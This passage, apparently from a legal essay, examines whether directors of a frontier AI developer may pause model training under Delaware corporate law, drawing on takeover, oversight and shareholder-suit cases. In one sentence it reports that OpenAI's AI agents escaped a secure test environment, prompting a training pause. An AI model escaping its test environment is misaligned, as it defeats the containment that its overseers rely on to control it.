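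The business judgment rule, if it survived, would protect the pause itself. In *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), the Delaware Supreme Court said that the rule can cover a conscious decision not to act but does not cover directors who never considered the question. Gross negligence also removes the protection. In the best-known example, *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), a board approved the sale of its company after a two-hour meeting without seeing the documents. A board that halted training after a short phone call would be in a similar position.

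She might also argue that the pause wasted corporate assets, since the company would still be paying for chips and researchers. Delaware law defines waste as an exchange so one-sided that no reasonable person would agree to it. Will noted that Simeone could not have met this test, because Disney had not given away any asset for an unreasonably small return. A developer that pauses keeps its chips and can use them to serve customers or test the safety of its existing models. A waste claim would therefore almost certainly fail, unless the company kept paying for a huge data centre that it had no plan to use.

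The exculpation clause would then bar most claims for damages against the directors, including claims for gross negligence. The chief executive has less protection. Delaware has allowed such clauses to cover senior officers since 2022, but not in derivative suits. If the chief executive had ordered the halt without consulting the board, the company could in principle seek damages from him for gross negligence, though the board would usually decide whether to sue.

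Even a shareholder who won might get little. A trial would probably take place long after the six-month pause ended, so an order to resume training would be pointless. Any damages would have to exclude income the company had merely postponed, and subtract what it had saved by avoiding risk.

She would have a much better chance if the chief executive had pressed for the pause while secretly owning a large stake in a rival, and most of the directors depended on him. She could then argue that a demand on the board was futile, and he might have to prove that the pause was fair to the company. Full disclosure would help him. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) explains that Delaware's 2025 amendments created a safe harbour for transactions in which directors or officers have an interest. If the other directors know about the interest and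 approve the transaction in good faith, a court generally cannot award damages or block it. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) reports that the court upheld this protection in February 2026. The safe harbour would fit an agreement with the rival better than a decision to pause alone, because it covers transactions.

The suit would also go forward if there were evidence of bad faith, such as board papers showing that the directors did not believe their own business case.

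### Putting numbers on a pause

Suppose the company is worth $1 trillion, and a serious accident with its next model would destroy $600 billion of that. The directors put the chance of such an accident at 10 percent, so the expected loss is $60 billion. The company loses $40 billion to its rivals if it pauses alone, but only $10 billion if they pause too.

The expected gain from a pause is the reduction in risk multiplied by $600 billion, minus the cost of the pause:

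| Who pauses | Accident risk after the pause | Expected loss avoided | Cost of the pause | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company alone | 5% | $30bn | $40bn | $10bn loss |
| The company alone | 2% | $48bn | $40bn | $8bn gain |
| The company and its rivals | 5% | $30bn | $10bn | $20bn gain |
| The company and its rivals | 2% | $48bn | $10bn | $38bn gain |

If the company pauses alone, it breaks even when the pause cuts the risk to about 3.3 percent. The pause therefore makes financial sense if the remaining risk is around 2 percent, but not if it is around 5 percent. Nobody can measure that risk with any confidence, because there is no long record of similar accidents. The head of safety and the head of sales could honestly defend different figures.

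A judge would know less about the technology than either of them, and would hear the case already knowing what had happened. If the chance of an accident was 10 percent, it would probably not have happened even without a pause. The company would then have an obvious $40 billion loss and no visible benefit, even if the decision had been sensible. If courts held directors liable for such losses, boards would become reluctant to pay for any precaution. So a court would look at how the board had reached its estimate, rather than choose between 2 percent and 5 percent itself.

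A board that accepted the 5 percent estimate could still have a rational case for pausing alone. It would be paying $40 billion to avoid an expected loss of $30 billion, but companies routinely buy insurance that costs more than the average payout because they want to avoid a disaster. Shareholders with many other investments may not want this insurance, but the choice belongs to the board. However, if the directors thought the pause would only cut the risk from 10 percent to 9.9 percent, they would be spending $40 billion to avoid an expected loss of $0.6 billion, and it would be hard to see a rational business purpose in that.

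The shareholder would also have to avoid Shlensky's mistake of counting only one side of the decision. If she alleged that the company had lost $40 billion of business, she would have to subtract the losses that the pause was meant to prevent.

When rivals pause too, the company gains whether the figure is 2 or 5 percent, and a reduction in risk of only 1.7 percentage points would cover the cost. The directors of an ordinary corporation could defend an agreed pause on financial grounds even if they were fairly sceptical about the danger.

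The example counts harm to people outside the company only when it leads to lawsuits, fines or lost customers for the company. The business judgment rule would normally also protect a board that saw the $8 billion gain from pausing and kept training anyway. Whether directors could ever be required to slow down is a separate question.

### Companies that gave up revenue

Some large companies have deliberately given up profitable sales, and their shareholders seem to have accepted it. In February 2014 the American pharmacy chain CVS announced that it would stop selling tobacco in its more than 7,600 stores. According to Chain Store Age, it expected to lose about $2 billion in revenue a year, with $1.5 billion coming from tobacco sales and $500 million from other purchases by tobacco customers. It ended the sales on September 3, nearly a month early, as Chain Store Age reported in *CVS Caremark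 changes name to CVS Health as stores stop selling tobacco* (2014).

This was a lot of money but a small part of CVS's business. PBS put the lost sales at 1.6 percent of revenue and the lost earnings at 17 cents a share each year. Analysts expected CVS to earn $4.47 a share that year, according to Lincoln Daily News' *CVS to become first major U.S. drugstore to drop cigarettes*, so the company was giving up roughly 4 percent of its profit.

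CVS had both a moral and a commercial reason to stop selling tobacco. *CVS Caremark Quits for Good* (2014), the company's own account of the decision, begins with the more than 480,000 deaths that smoking causes in the United States each year. The company's chief medical officer also thought that dropping tobacco would give CVS an advantage in making deals with physicians. Revenue rose 9.9 percent in 2014 to a record $139.4 billion, according to Sustainable Brands' *CVS Health Hits Record Sales After Knocking Out Tobacco*. But growth in pharmacy services made up for the lost tobacco sales, and that business might have grown anyway, so the record revenue does not prove that the decision paid for itself.

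Three technology companies restricted facial recognition in June 2020, during the protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd:

- **IBM** told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. It has not left the field entirely, and in 2023 it won a British government contract for a biometrics system that includes face matching.
- **Amazon** barred police from using its facial recognition service for one year, and in May 2021 extended the ban until further notice.
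- **Microsoft** said that it did not sell the technology to American police departments, and would not do so until the country had a national law to govern it. In 2024 it also barred them from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition.

Neither Amazon nor Microsoft appears to have lifted its restrictions since. In 2019, before the moratorium, some Amazon shareholders proposed a broader restriction under which the company would stop selling the technology to governments, but only 2.4 percent of the votes supported it.

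No shareholder seems to have brought a notable suit over CVS's decision or the facial recognition restrictions. That is encouraging for a board considering a pause, though the lack of suits may partly reflect how little money was at stake. Most of the shareholder suits over AI that lawyers reported in 2026 allege too little restraint. One alleges that Alphabet's directors ignored warnings about unlawful training on creative works and people's voices and images, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*. Another accuses Apple's directors and executives of knowingly using copyrighted material, according to Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*. These are only allegations, but they suggest that boards can also be sued for pressing ahead.

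Customers have sued over an alleged slowdown, but under competition law rather than for a breach of directors' duties. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) describes a claim that the companies reduced the value of subscriptions by coordinating.

### When the company stops its main activity

Halting the training of new models is a much bigger decision for a frontier developer than dropping tobacco was for CVS, which could remain a pharmacy chain, because the developer's future income depends on those models. The closest examples come from the AI companies themselves. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and that its largest planned such run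 was still on hold. It said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It paused training again in September after its AI agents escaped a secure test environment, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. Anthropic delayed its next model in November.

No shareholder appears to have sued over these decisions. They are only a partial test, because the pauses were short or recent, both companies are public benefit corporations, and OpenAI could point to specific security failures. If an ordinary corporation halted its main activity for a year because of a more general fear about AI, the decision would be harder to defend.

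The business judgment rule has no exception for a company's main activity. But more money is at stake when a company pauses that activity, so a court would expect the board to gather more information, and a shareholder would find it easier to argue that no rational business purpose could justify the cost. Delaware law requires a shareholder vote before a company dissolves or sells substantially all its assets. A developer that halts training for six months does neither, since it keeps its staff and chips and can go on selling its existing models. If the halt had no end date, though, researchers would leave and the models would become obsolete. A shareholder might then argue that the board was winding up the company without the required vote. A court might well reject this new argument, but it would be more serious than a complaint about six months of lost sales.

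## Time, Revlon and Twitter: takeover bids for a company that pauses

If a pause lowers a company's share price, the company becomes cheaper to buy. A buyer who thinks the pause is a mistake can offer shareholders more than the market price, take control and restart training. Delaware law comes closest to a duty to maximise price when a company faces a takeover bid, but the duty begins only when the directors decide to sell.

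### Revlon and the duty to get the best price

In June 1985 Ronald Perelman, who ran Pantry Pride, suggested buying the cosmetics maker Revlon for $40 to $50 a share. Revlon's chief executive, who strongly disliked him, refused. Pantry Pride then offered $47.50 a share directly to shareholders in a hostile bid, meaning one that the board opposes. Revlon's bankers had already called $45 grossly inadequate. The directors adopted a poison pill and swapped 10 million of the company's shares for notes, a form of debt.

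Pantry Pride kept raising its bid, and the directors looked for a buyer they preferred. On October 3 they agreed to sell Revlon to Forstmann Little, an investment firm, for $56 a share. The deal removed some of the protections attached to the notes, whose price fell, and angry noteholders threatened to sue. Pantry Pride bid $56.25. Forstmann answered with $57.25 and a promise to support the notes, but it wanted a good deal in return:

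- an option to buy two Revlon divisions for at least $100 million less than the bankers' valuation if another bidder acquired 40 percent of the shares;
- a promise that Revlon would not negotiate with anyone else;
- a $25 million fee if the deal fell through.

The board accepted. Pantry Pride raised its bid to $58 and asked the Court of Chancery to block these terms, which it did.

Justice Moore upheld that decision for the Supreme Court of Delaware in *Revlon, Inc. v. MacAndrews & Forbes Holdings, Inc.* (1986). He approved the poison pill and the share swap because the early bids were too low and the directors had responded reasonably. But once the directors authorised management to negotiate a sale, they became "auctioneers charged with getting the best price for the stockholders". Instead, they ended the auction for a very small improvement in price, mainly to protect the noteholders and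 avoid being sued by them.

Moore also limited how far directors may consider people other than shareholders. They may do so while a company remains independent, if shareholders get some related benefit, but not during an auction. Ann Lipton, a law professor quoted in the Gulf Times in 2022, explained that shareholders who are about to be paid in cash will not benefit from the company's later culture or reputation.

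Under *Revlon* and the decisions that followed it, the duty to seek the best price arises in three situations:

1. The board starts an active process to sell the company, or to reorganise it in a way that clearly breaks it up.
2. The board responds to a bid by abandoning its long-term strategy and seeking another deal that would break up the company.
3. The board pursues a deal that would transfer control to a single buyer or group, or would pay shareholders off in cash.

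The third situation comes largely from a 1994 ruling on Paramount, the film company. A merger in which two widely held companies exchange shares normally does not trigger the duty, because no single owner controls the combined company. Receiving a bid does not trigger it either. In *Lyondell Chemical v. Ryan* (2009), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the duty began when the directors started negotiating a sale, not two months earlier, when a likely buyer made its interest public.

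### Time and Airgas: boards that refused more money

Time, the magazine publisher, agreed in March 1989 to merge with the entertainment company Warner through an exchange of shares. On June 7 Paramount offered Time's shareholders $175 a share in cash. The shares had been trading at $126 and rose to $170 the next day. Time's shareholders were due to vote on the Warner merger on June 23, and many would probably have preferred Paramount's money. The board therefore changed the deal so that Time would borrow heavily and buy Warner outright, which did not require a vote. Paramount raised its offer to $200, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Time Inc. Decision* (1989), but the directors still refused.

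Chancellor William Allen declined to stop them. He wrote that running the company was the directors' job, not the shareholders' (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Paramount Loses Its Bid to Block Time-Warner Deal*). The Delaware Supreme Court upheld his decision in *Paramount Communications, Inc. v. Time Inc* (1989). It found that Time had not put itself up for sale, even though Warner's shareholders would have owned about 62 percent of the merged company under the original plan. It also rejected the argument that a cash bid for all the shares can threaten a company only by being too low. The directors could protect a carefully developed long-term plan, and did not have to give it up for a quick profit unless the plan clearly had no basis.

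The Time ruling is the most useful takeover ruling for a board that wants to pause. But Time's executives had been considering a move into entertainment since 1983, and the board had approved the strategy in principle almost a year before Paramount's bid. A developer could similarly argue that its plan came before the bid if it had adopted a pause after months of study and had planned what would follow. If it announced the pause the week after a bid arrived, it would look as if it were trying to put the bidder off.

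The Airgas case went further. In early 2010, Air Products offered $60 a share in cash for Airgas, a supplier of industrial gases. In December it made a "best and final" offer of $70, while Airgas insisted that the right price was $78 (LexisNexis gives both figures). Shareholders had by then elected three directors nominated by Air Products, but JD Supra reported that the whole board, including those three, concluded that the offer was inadequate.

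The judge, Chancellor Chandler, had decided the Craigslist case a few months earlier. He let Airgas keep its poison pill even though a full year had passed and the shareholders knew the board's views, as Potter Anderson's *Air Products and Chemicals, Inc. v. Airgas, Inc* explains. He thought the pill had already served its purpose, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Chancery Court Upholds Poison Pill in Takeover Battle for Airgas* (2011), but he followed the state Supreme Court's precedents. Air Products gave up, and five years later another company bought Airgas for $143 a share. The shareholders who waited did very well, though nobody could have been sure of that in 2011.

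In both cases the directors said that refusing would make shareholders better off in the long run. Newmark and Buckmaster also relied on the Time ruling, but they could not show that protecting Craigslist's culture would do the same. A developer's board can therefore refuse a bid because it believes the company is worth more with the pause. It has a much weaker case if it admits that the bid is generous but says that the pause matters more.

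### Did Twitter's directors have to accept Musk's offer?

By April 4, 2022, Elon Musk had acquired more than 9 percent of Twitter, according to the Delaware Courts' *Luigi Crispo v. Elon R. Musk et al*. Ten days later he offered to buy the company for $54.20 a share in cash, or about $44 billion. The board adopted a poison pill the next day but accepted the offer on April 25. The offer was 38 percent above the market price before he disclosed his stake, a premium of more than $10 billion for the other shareholders.

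Twitter's chief executive told employees that the board had compared Musk's offer with the company's intrinsic value, according to *What Musk's Twitter Deal Means for Stakeholder Capitalism* (2022). In Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that the offer was so far above the valuation by the board's advisers that rejecting it would have breached the directors' fiduciary duties, even if they had distrusted Musk and not wanted him to "police the public square".

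Jeffrey Gordon, a law professor at Columbia, took the opposite view soon after the deal. He wrote in *The Twitter Board Bears Personal Responsibility for a Bad Outcome*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that the board was "under no legal compulsion" to sell. Only a third of the directors faced election each year, and those standing in May 2022 were unopposed. If the board had kept its poison pill, Musk could not have won control until 2024. Gordon thought the directors should at least have questioned Musk closely about his plans and negotiated terms on how he would run the site.

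Gordon is right that *Revlon* did not force the directors to sell, because the duty to get the best price arose only when they began to negotiate a cash sale. His claim that a board may refuse a buyer who would impose costs on the community is more doubtful. The National Law Review's *The Horror! The Horror!* (2023) says, more strictly, that Delaware directors may consider other groups only where this serves shareholders, and Moore's opinion in *Revlon* supports that view.

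Twitter's directors therefore needed a business reason to refuse Musk's offer, and at his price they had very little basis for one. Airgas's directors had believed their company was worth $78 a share when the bidder offered $70, but Twitter's directors apparently did not believe theirs was worth more than the $54.20 Musk offered. When technology shares fell that summer and Musk tried to withdraw, the directors sued to make him pay. The price was the main reason they sold, and the law mattered mainly because it gave them no clear right to refuse a very good price for the sake of the public. Gadinis says that a public benefit corporation is meant to avoid this situation, since its directors may weigh the public benefit against the price.

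### A bid for a developer that has paused

Consider again an ordinary Delaware corporation worth $1 trillion whose shares fall by 15 percent after it announces a pause. The market now values it at $850 billion. A rival offers $950 billion in cash and says it will restart training at once.

If the directors honestly believe, on proper advice, that the company will be worth $1.1 trillion once the pause ends, they can refuse the bid and keep a poison pill in place. Their position would resemble Airgas's under the intermediate test for takeover defences. If their own forecast is $900 billion, their position is much closer to Twitter's. They might still defend the pause as part of a long-term plan, but the bidder would use their forecast against them.

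Suppose the directors decide to sell, and a second bidder offers $930 billion and promises to continue the pause. If both offers are equally likely to go through, the directors have to take the $950 billion. Choosing the lower offer for humanity's sake would put other interests ahead of the shareholders', as Revlon's board did when it favoured its noteholders, even though the motive would be better. Once the directors have decided to sell, then, the first step of the claim, that they must maximise value for shareholders, is true in its strong form. A board that wants to protect a pause should therefore be very reluctant to start selling the company.

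Few buyers could make such an offer for one of the largest developers. Twitter cost $44 billion, and even Musk needed banks and other investors to help pay for it. The Irish Times' *Will Anthropic's $2tn IPO make AI safer or more dangerous?* (2026) put Anthropic's value before its listing at about 45 times as much. Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?* describes Musk's unsolicited bid of $97.4 billion for OpenAI's nonprofit arm in 2025, which OpenAI's board rejected. Another technology giant could offer its own shares instead of cash, though competition authorities would probably examine the merger closely. A hostile takeover is a more realistic threat to a smaller developer, or to one whose shares have collapsed.

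### Replacing the board without buying the company

Shareholders can end a pause without a takeover. An activist investor, who buys a small stake to change how a company is run, can nominate directors and ask other shareholders to vote for them. In 2021 the investment firm Engine No. 1 won three of the twelve seats on ExxonMobil's board while owning about 0.02 percent of the shares, because large funds supported it. But activists do not always push for faster growth. Engine No. 1 wanted ExxonMobil to spend its capital more carefully and prepare for a shift away from fossil fuels.

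A poison pill limits how many shares an investor can buy, but it does not prevent an election. Delaware judges are much less tolerant of boards that interfere with voting. In *Blasius Industries v. Atlas* (1988), Allen cancelled a board's decision to add two directors while a shareholder was trying to win a majority of the board seats. He accepted that the directors had acted in good faith, but thought they had no right to stop the shareholders from choosing a new board.

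How long directors can hold out depends on when they face election. If all the seats are open each year, an activist could replace the whole board at the next annual meeting. A staggered board delays this. Airgas had nine directors, a third of whom faced election each year, so a bidder needed two meetings to win a majority, according to Quimbee's *Air Products and Chemicals, Inc. v. Airgas, Inc*. Air Products persuaded shareholders to move the second meeting forward to January 2011, four months after the first, but the Delaware Supreme Court overturned the change. A six-month pause could easily end before shareholders had a chance to vote on it, while a three-year pause would have to survive at least one election that could change control of the board.

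A shareholder with enough votes can replace the board at an election without finding the legal fault in the pause that a lawsuit would require. She can say that the pause was careful, honest and lawful but that she would rather have the money. The old directors pay no damages, and the new ones can restart training immediately. The new directors owe the same fiduciary duties as the old board, and the business judgment rule protects their decision too.

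Long before any vote, directors may refuse to pause, or agree only to a short delay, because they expect to lose the next election otherwise. They may tell the public that their duty to shareholders left them no choice, when they mostly wanted to keep their seats. Boards can also face pressure without an election, as OpenAI's board did in 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman and soon had to take him back.

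### Founders who cannot be outvoted

These threats are much weaker where founders hold most of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg held about 61 percent of the votes at Meta in 2025, with roughly an eighth of the shares. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held just over half the votes at Alphabet. Musk held almost four-fifths of the votes at SpaceX before it merged with his AI company, xAI, in 2026. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, so Delaware's takeover rulings do not bind its board.

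Ortutay reports that Anthropic's founders also hold a majority, 50.1 percent, of the shareholder votes that elect three of its seven directors. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that a special class of share will let the founders largely run the company indefinitely.

A founder with a majority of the votes can protect a pause from almost everyone else, because no bidder can gain control unless he sells and no activist can defeat the directors he supports. Zuckerberg could keep Meta's board in office through a pause of several years even if every other shareholder opposed it. But he could also replace directors who voted for a pause against his wishes, so the board's freedom to pause depends in practice on whether he agrees.

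A founder who controls the vote can still be sued. Ford held a majority at his company, and Newmark and Buckmaster together held one at Craigslist, but minority shareholders who could not outvote them sued. A founder who imposed a pause might therefore be more likely to be sued than a board without a controlling shareholder, because unhappy investors could vote that board out instead.

Alphabet is less secure against a takeover than Meta. Page and Brin each hold only about a quarter of the votes, so if they disagreed about a pause, the outside shareholders would decide between them.

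## Meta and Boeing: whether directors could be obliged to slow down

Mark Zuckerberg holds enough votes at Meta to resist investors who want the company to make more money. In October 2022 a shareholder, James McRitchie, sued him and Meta's other directors, alleging that they pursued profit at everyone else's expense. If McRitchie had won, the directors of a frontier AI developer might have had a duty to their shareholders to pause whenever a new model endangered the wider economy. Boeing's shareholders instead alleged that directors had neglected the safety of the company's own aircraft, and their case got much further in court.

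### A shareholder who owned the whole market

*Lawsuit Against Meta Invokes Modern Portfolio Theory To Protect Diversified Shareholders* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2022) describes McRitchie's objections to conduct that the whistleblower Frances Haugen had revealed, to Meta's large share buybacks and to the board's rejection of shareholder proposals on wider harms. Meta's own research had found that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Staff had warned that a change to Facebook's algorithm was making the site "an angrier place". The board pointed to $5 billion of spending on safety, but Meta had spent $44 billion on buybacks in 2021.

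McRitchie argued that prudent investors spread their money across the market, so their returns depend more on the whole economy than on any one company. Institutions, most of them broadly diversified, owned 75 percent of Meta's publicly traded shares. He concluded that a duty to "stockholders" must be a duty to diversified investors, and that directors may not raise Meta's profits in ways that cost the rest of the economy more than Meta gained. He also argued that Zuckerberg had a conflict of interest, because his fortune was mostly in Meta. The directors would then have had to prove that their decisions were entirely fair, the test Craigslist's founders failed.

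The argument fits a pause fairly well. Suppose a pause costs a developer $40 billion and cuts by one percentage point the chance of a disaster that would destroy $10 trillion of value at other companies. A fund that owns 5 percent of every company loses $2 billion on the developer but avoids an expected loss of $5 billion elsewhere. A founder whose whole fortune is a 13 percent stake in the developer loses $5.2 billion, with no offsetting benefit to other holdings.

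### Why the court refused

Vice Chancellor Travis Laster, the judge in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, dismissed the suit in April 2024. Laster (2024) took the problem of harm to outsiders seriously, but held that directors' duties are specific to the firm they serve.

He relied partly on the Revlon case, in which the directors wrongly favoured the noteholders. Revlon had issued the notes in exchange for shares only weeks before the auction, so many of the noteholders were probably still shareholders. If shareholders' holdings of Revlon's own debt did not count, their shares in other companies could hardly count either.

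Laster also reasoned that the duty arises because shareholders entrust capital to one company, and its directors' task is to make that capital grow. American courts had understood the duty this way since the early nineteenth century, and McRitchie could show only that some academics and investor groups preferred another rule.

Laster was also not convinced that the other rule would be better for the public. He cited the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who point out that an investor with shares in every company in an industry may gain if they all produce less and charge more, although customers lose. This is awkward for anyone who would use the diversified-investor argument to support an agreed pause, because competition authorities have a similar suspicion of rivals who slow down together.

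Laster's last objection was that companies that disliked such a duty could incorporate in another state, so Delaware had little power to impose it. He thought company law was "the wrong tool for the job" and that laws and regulations should deal with harm to outsiders instead.

A company can still adopt McRitchie's rule by writing it into its charter, and Laster drafted sample clauses for this. That is of little use to Meta's outside shareholders, because changing the charter requires the board's approval and a majority of the votes, which Zuckerberg controls. It would be more useful to the founders of a new AI company.

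A shareholder therefore has no right to sue for a pause over harm to their other investments. People who own no shares have even less basis for such a claim, though they may be able to sue the company under other laws if it injures them.

A board that wants to pause may still treat harm to outsiders as a risk to the company. Laster wrote that directors who let their company become a "pariah" by harming the broader economy will not create durable value for its shareholders.

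### What diversified investors can say in reply

Jeffrey Gordon, the Columbia professor who criticised Twitter's board, agrees that courts cannot compel directors to serve diversified investors. But in *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024), published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he argues that Laster's language went too far, because directors may choose to serve those investors.

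Gordon says that boards already do this. They pay out cash to shareholders and avoid buying unrelated businesses, although a company with more cash and more varied businesses would be safer for someone with all her savings in it. Diversified investors prefer the riskier company because their other shares protect them, and standard models of share prices assume that investors are diversified.

He also cites *Sinclair Oil v. Levien* (1971), in which a parent company took large dividends from its Venezuelan subsidiary to invest the money elsewhere. The Delaware Supreme Court applied the business judgment rule because the other shareholders had received the same dividend per share. Gordon argues that if a controlling owner's outside investments can influence a company, other shareholders' outside investments should be able to as well. Shareholders who think the board has gone too far can vote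 against it.

Frederick Alexander, whose organisation The Shareholder Commons assisted McRitchie, wanted directors to be required, not just permitted, to weigh their decisions' effects on other companies. In *Decision on Lawsuit Against Facebook Will Decide How Companies Measure Financial Success*, he warned that a rule of maximising each company's own value would require companies to use resources very inefficiently whenever this raised their own returns. This is a good economic argument, but it supports a safety law or a tax on harmful activity at least as well as a new fiduciary duty. Under Alexander's rule, a judge would have to decide whether a pause was worth more to thousands of other companies than it cost the developer.

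Gordon's reply is better because it does not require judges to do this. It is still one scholar's view of what the business judgment rule allows, and a cautious board would use it only to support reasons connected to its own company.

McRitchie also argued that Meta's directors had failed in their oversight because the company had no system for monitoring the damage it did to its investors' other holdings. Laster rejected this too, because directors who have no duty to protect those holdings have no duty to monitor damage to them.

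### From Caremark to Boeing

The duty of oversight can be useful to shareholders when the harm falls on the company itself. It is usually named after Caremark, a health care company that prosecutors accused of paying doctors to refer patients to it. The case cost the company about $250 million, and shareholders sued. Chancellor Allen, who also decided the Time case, approved a modest settlement of their suit in 1996. He said directors must try in good faith to make sure that information about legal violations reaches them, but he thought few claims against directors would be harder to win.

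The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors can be liable if they never tried to set up a reporting system, or if they had one and consciously ignored what they learned from it. In either case, they are liable only if they knew they were failing in their duty.

Shareholders made more progress in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), when the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously revived a dismissed lawsuit over listeria in Blue Bell ice cream. The contamination forced the company to recall all its products in 2015 and, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability*, killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee on food safety, did not discuss it regularly and did not require managers to report problems. Food safety was "mission critical" because Blue Bell made little besides ice cream.

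The case went to trial in February 2026. A Blue Bell executive testified that the company found possible listeria in 2011, but that its chief executive at the time stopped further testing and sold the products, as Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026) reported. At closing arguments in July, the judge asked whether "loose, unwritten expectations" about what managers should report could count as a reporting system. The defence answered that directors were not liable even for a complete failure of oversight unless they knew they were neglecting their duty. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Victory, Blue Bell Trial Shape Board Oversight Duties* (2026) said in August that a ruling might come later that year.

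Boeing's shareholders sued after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. They alleged that the board had no tools for monitoring aircraft safety until after the crashes. The board did not receive a basic safety briefing until the end of April 2019, several weeks after regulators had grounded the aircraft, according to Insurance Journal's *Boeing Directors Seek Dismissal of Investors’ Lawsuit Over 737 MAX Safety* (2021). Boeing replied that it had robust, long-standing systems for telling the board about significant risks.

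In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the main oversight claim against Boeing's directors proceed. She called the first crash a red flag about the aircraft's flight-control software that the board "should have heeded but instead ignored" (Carrier Management, 2021). The directors settled two months later for $237.5 million, and Boeing agreed to create a board committee on aerospace safety and to have at least three directors with relevant expertise. The payment was large for a suit of this kind, but it covered only a little over 1 percent of what the crashes cost Boeing, which *Boeing board members will have to face lawsuit over 737 Max crashes* (Feeley and Johnsson, 2021) put at more than $20 billion.

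### Boeing's second lawsuit

On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of another Boeing aircraft at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts for a repair and never put them back. Eight people suffered minor injuries, and shareholders sued again.

This time the shareholders lost. Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, found that the board had discussed airplane safety at every meeting and that its new safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. The directors had received many reports about defective parts, inexperienced workers and poor records, along with management's plans for dealing with these problems. Even gross negligence would not have been enough to make the directors liable, and Zurn held that the reports described continuing risks, not violations that the directors had decided to ignore.

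Debevoise's lawyers conclude that directors can be liable over a red flag only if it clearly signaled illegality or impending damage to the company and they consciously ignored it. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) adds that the red flag must be closely related to the harm that followed. A board that hears about many dangers and makes some attempt to deal with them is therefore fairly safe from liability, even if the attempt fails.

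Such suits sometimes succeed, or at least survive. In January 2026 the Court of Chancery allowed an oversight claim over sexual misconduct to proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026). Six months earlier, Meta's directors went on trial over an $8 billion claim that they ignored warnings about Cambridge Analytica, a firm that harvested users' data. They settled on the second day, according to Bloomberg Law's *This Week in Chancery Court*. Meta had already paid the Federal Trade Commission a $5 billion penalty over its handling of users' privacy. The shareholders suing over Cambridge Analytica could point to legal violations and a loss to Meta itself, neither of which McRitchie had relied on.

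### Ignored warnings about a dangerous model

No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk by May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Most recent writing on the subject is about companies that use AI, but much of it also applies to AI developers.

Suppose a developer's safety team finds that a new model can help amateurs make a biological weapon. Managers keep the report to themselves, and no director has ever asked to see such reports. The company releases the model, someone uses it in an attack, and the company pays billions in damages. A court would very probably treat model safety as mission critical for a frontier developer, and these directors would be in much the same position as Blue Bell's. Matera (2026), in *Algorithmic Oversight*, observes that the doctrine has always been structured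 around information, so a board that had arranged to receive none would face a serious risk of liability.

The boards of frontier developers are more likely to resemble Boeing's in the second case. They receive test results, discuss them and approve a release with some safeguards. If the safeguards fail, shareholders can argue that the board should have waited, but the choice between a pause, more testing and a restricted release is a business decision. Shareholders would have to show that the directors knew their response was a sham.

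The scarcity of AI law also makes these claims harder to win. Zurn distinguished legal compliance, where rules tell a board what to do, from business risk, which boards must judge for themselves. Delaware courts are very reluctant to hold directors liable over business risk. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) argues that the duty of oversight fills the gap left by the lack of a comprehensive AI statute. That is sensible advice for a board but less convincing as a prediction about lawsuits, because fewer laws mean fewer violations for directors to ignore.

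*The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, a post from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, suggests that the duty could extend to some risks that no binding law covers, but only if the company depends heavily on the technology, the risk is widespread, and voluntary standards call for action. The post cites a 2022 case about the hacking of the software company SolarWinds. But that suit failed, and the judge noted that no Delaware court had ever imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk. He could imagine such liability only in an extreme case. Releasing a model that the directors themselves expected to cause a catastrophe might be one.

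SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, makes the legal route somewhat easier. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a board learned that the company was breaking its own framework and did nothing, shareholders could point to a known violation of law. But developers write these frameworks themselves and could write vague ones, which are harder to break.

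Warnings about AI can also be hard to interpret. Bongiorno and colleagues point out that AI systems are often black boxes, which makes them harder to monitor and accidents harder to investigate. These difficulties could help directors in court. A report that a model has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster is alarming, but the board still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

Even a strong oversight claim would be a poor way to obtain a pause, because shareholders normally sue after the company has suffered the loss. After the panel blew out, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded 171 aircraft within hours and soon capped Boeing's production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month. The shareholders lost their suit more than two and a half years after the accident. The prospect of a suit may still help beforehand, because it gives directors a personal reason to ask for warnings and to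 record how they responded.

### Breaking the law for profit

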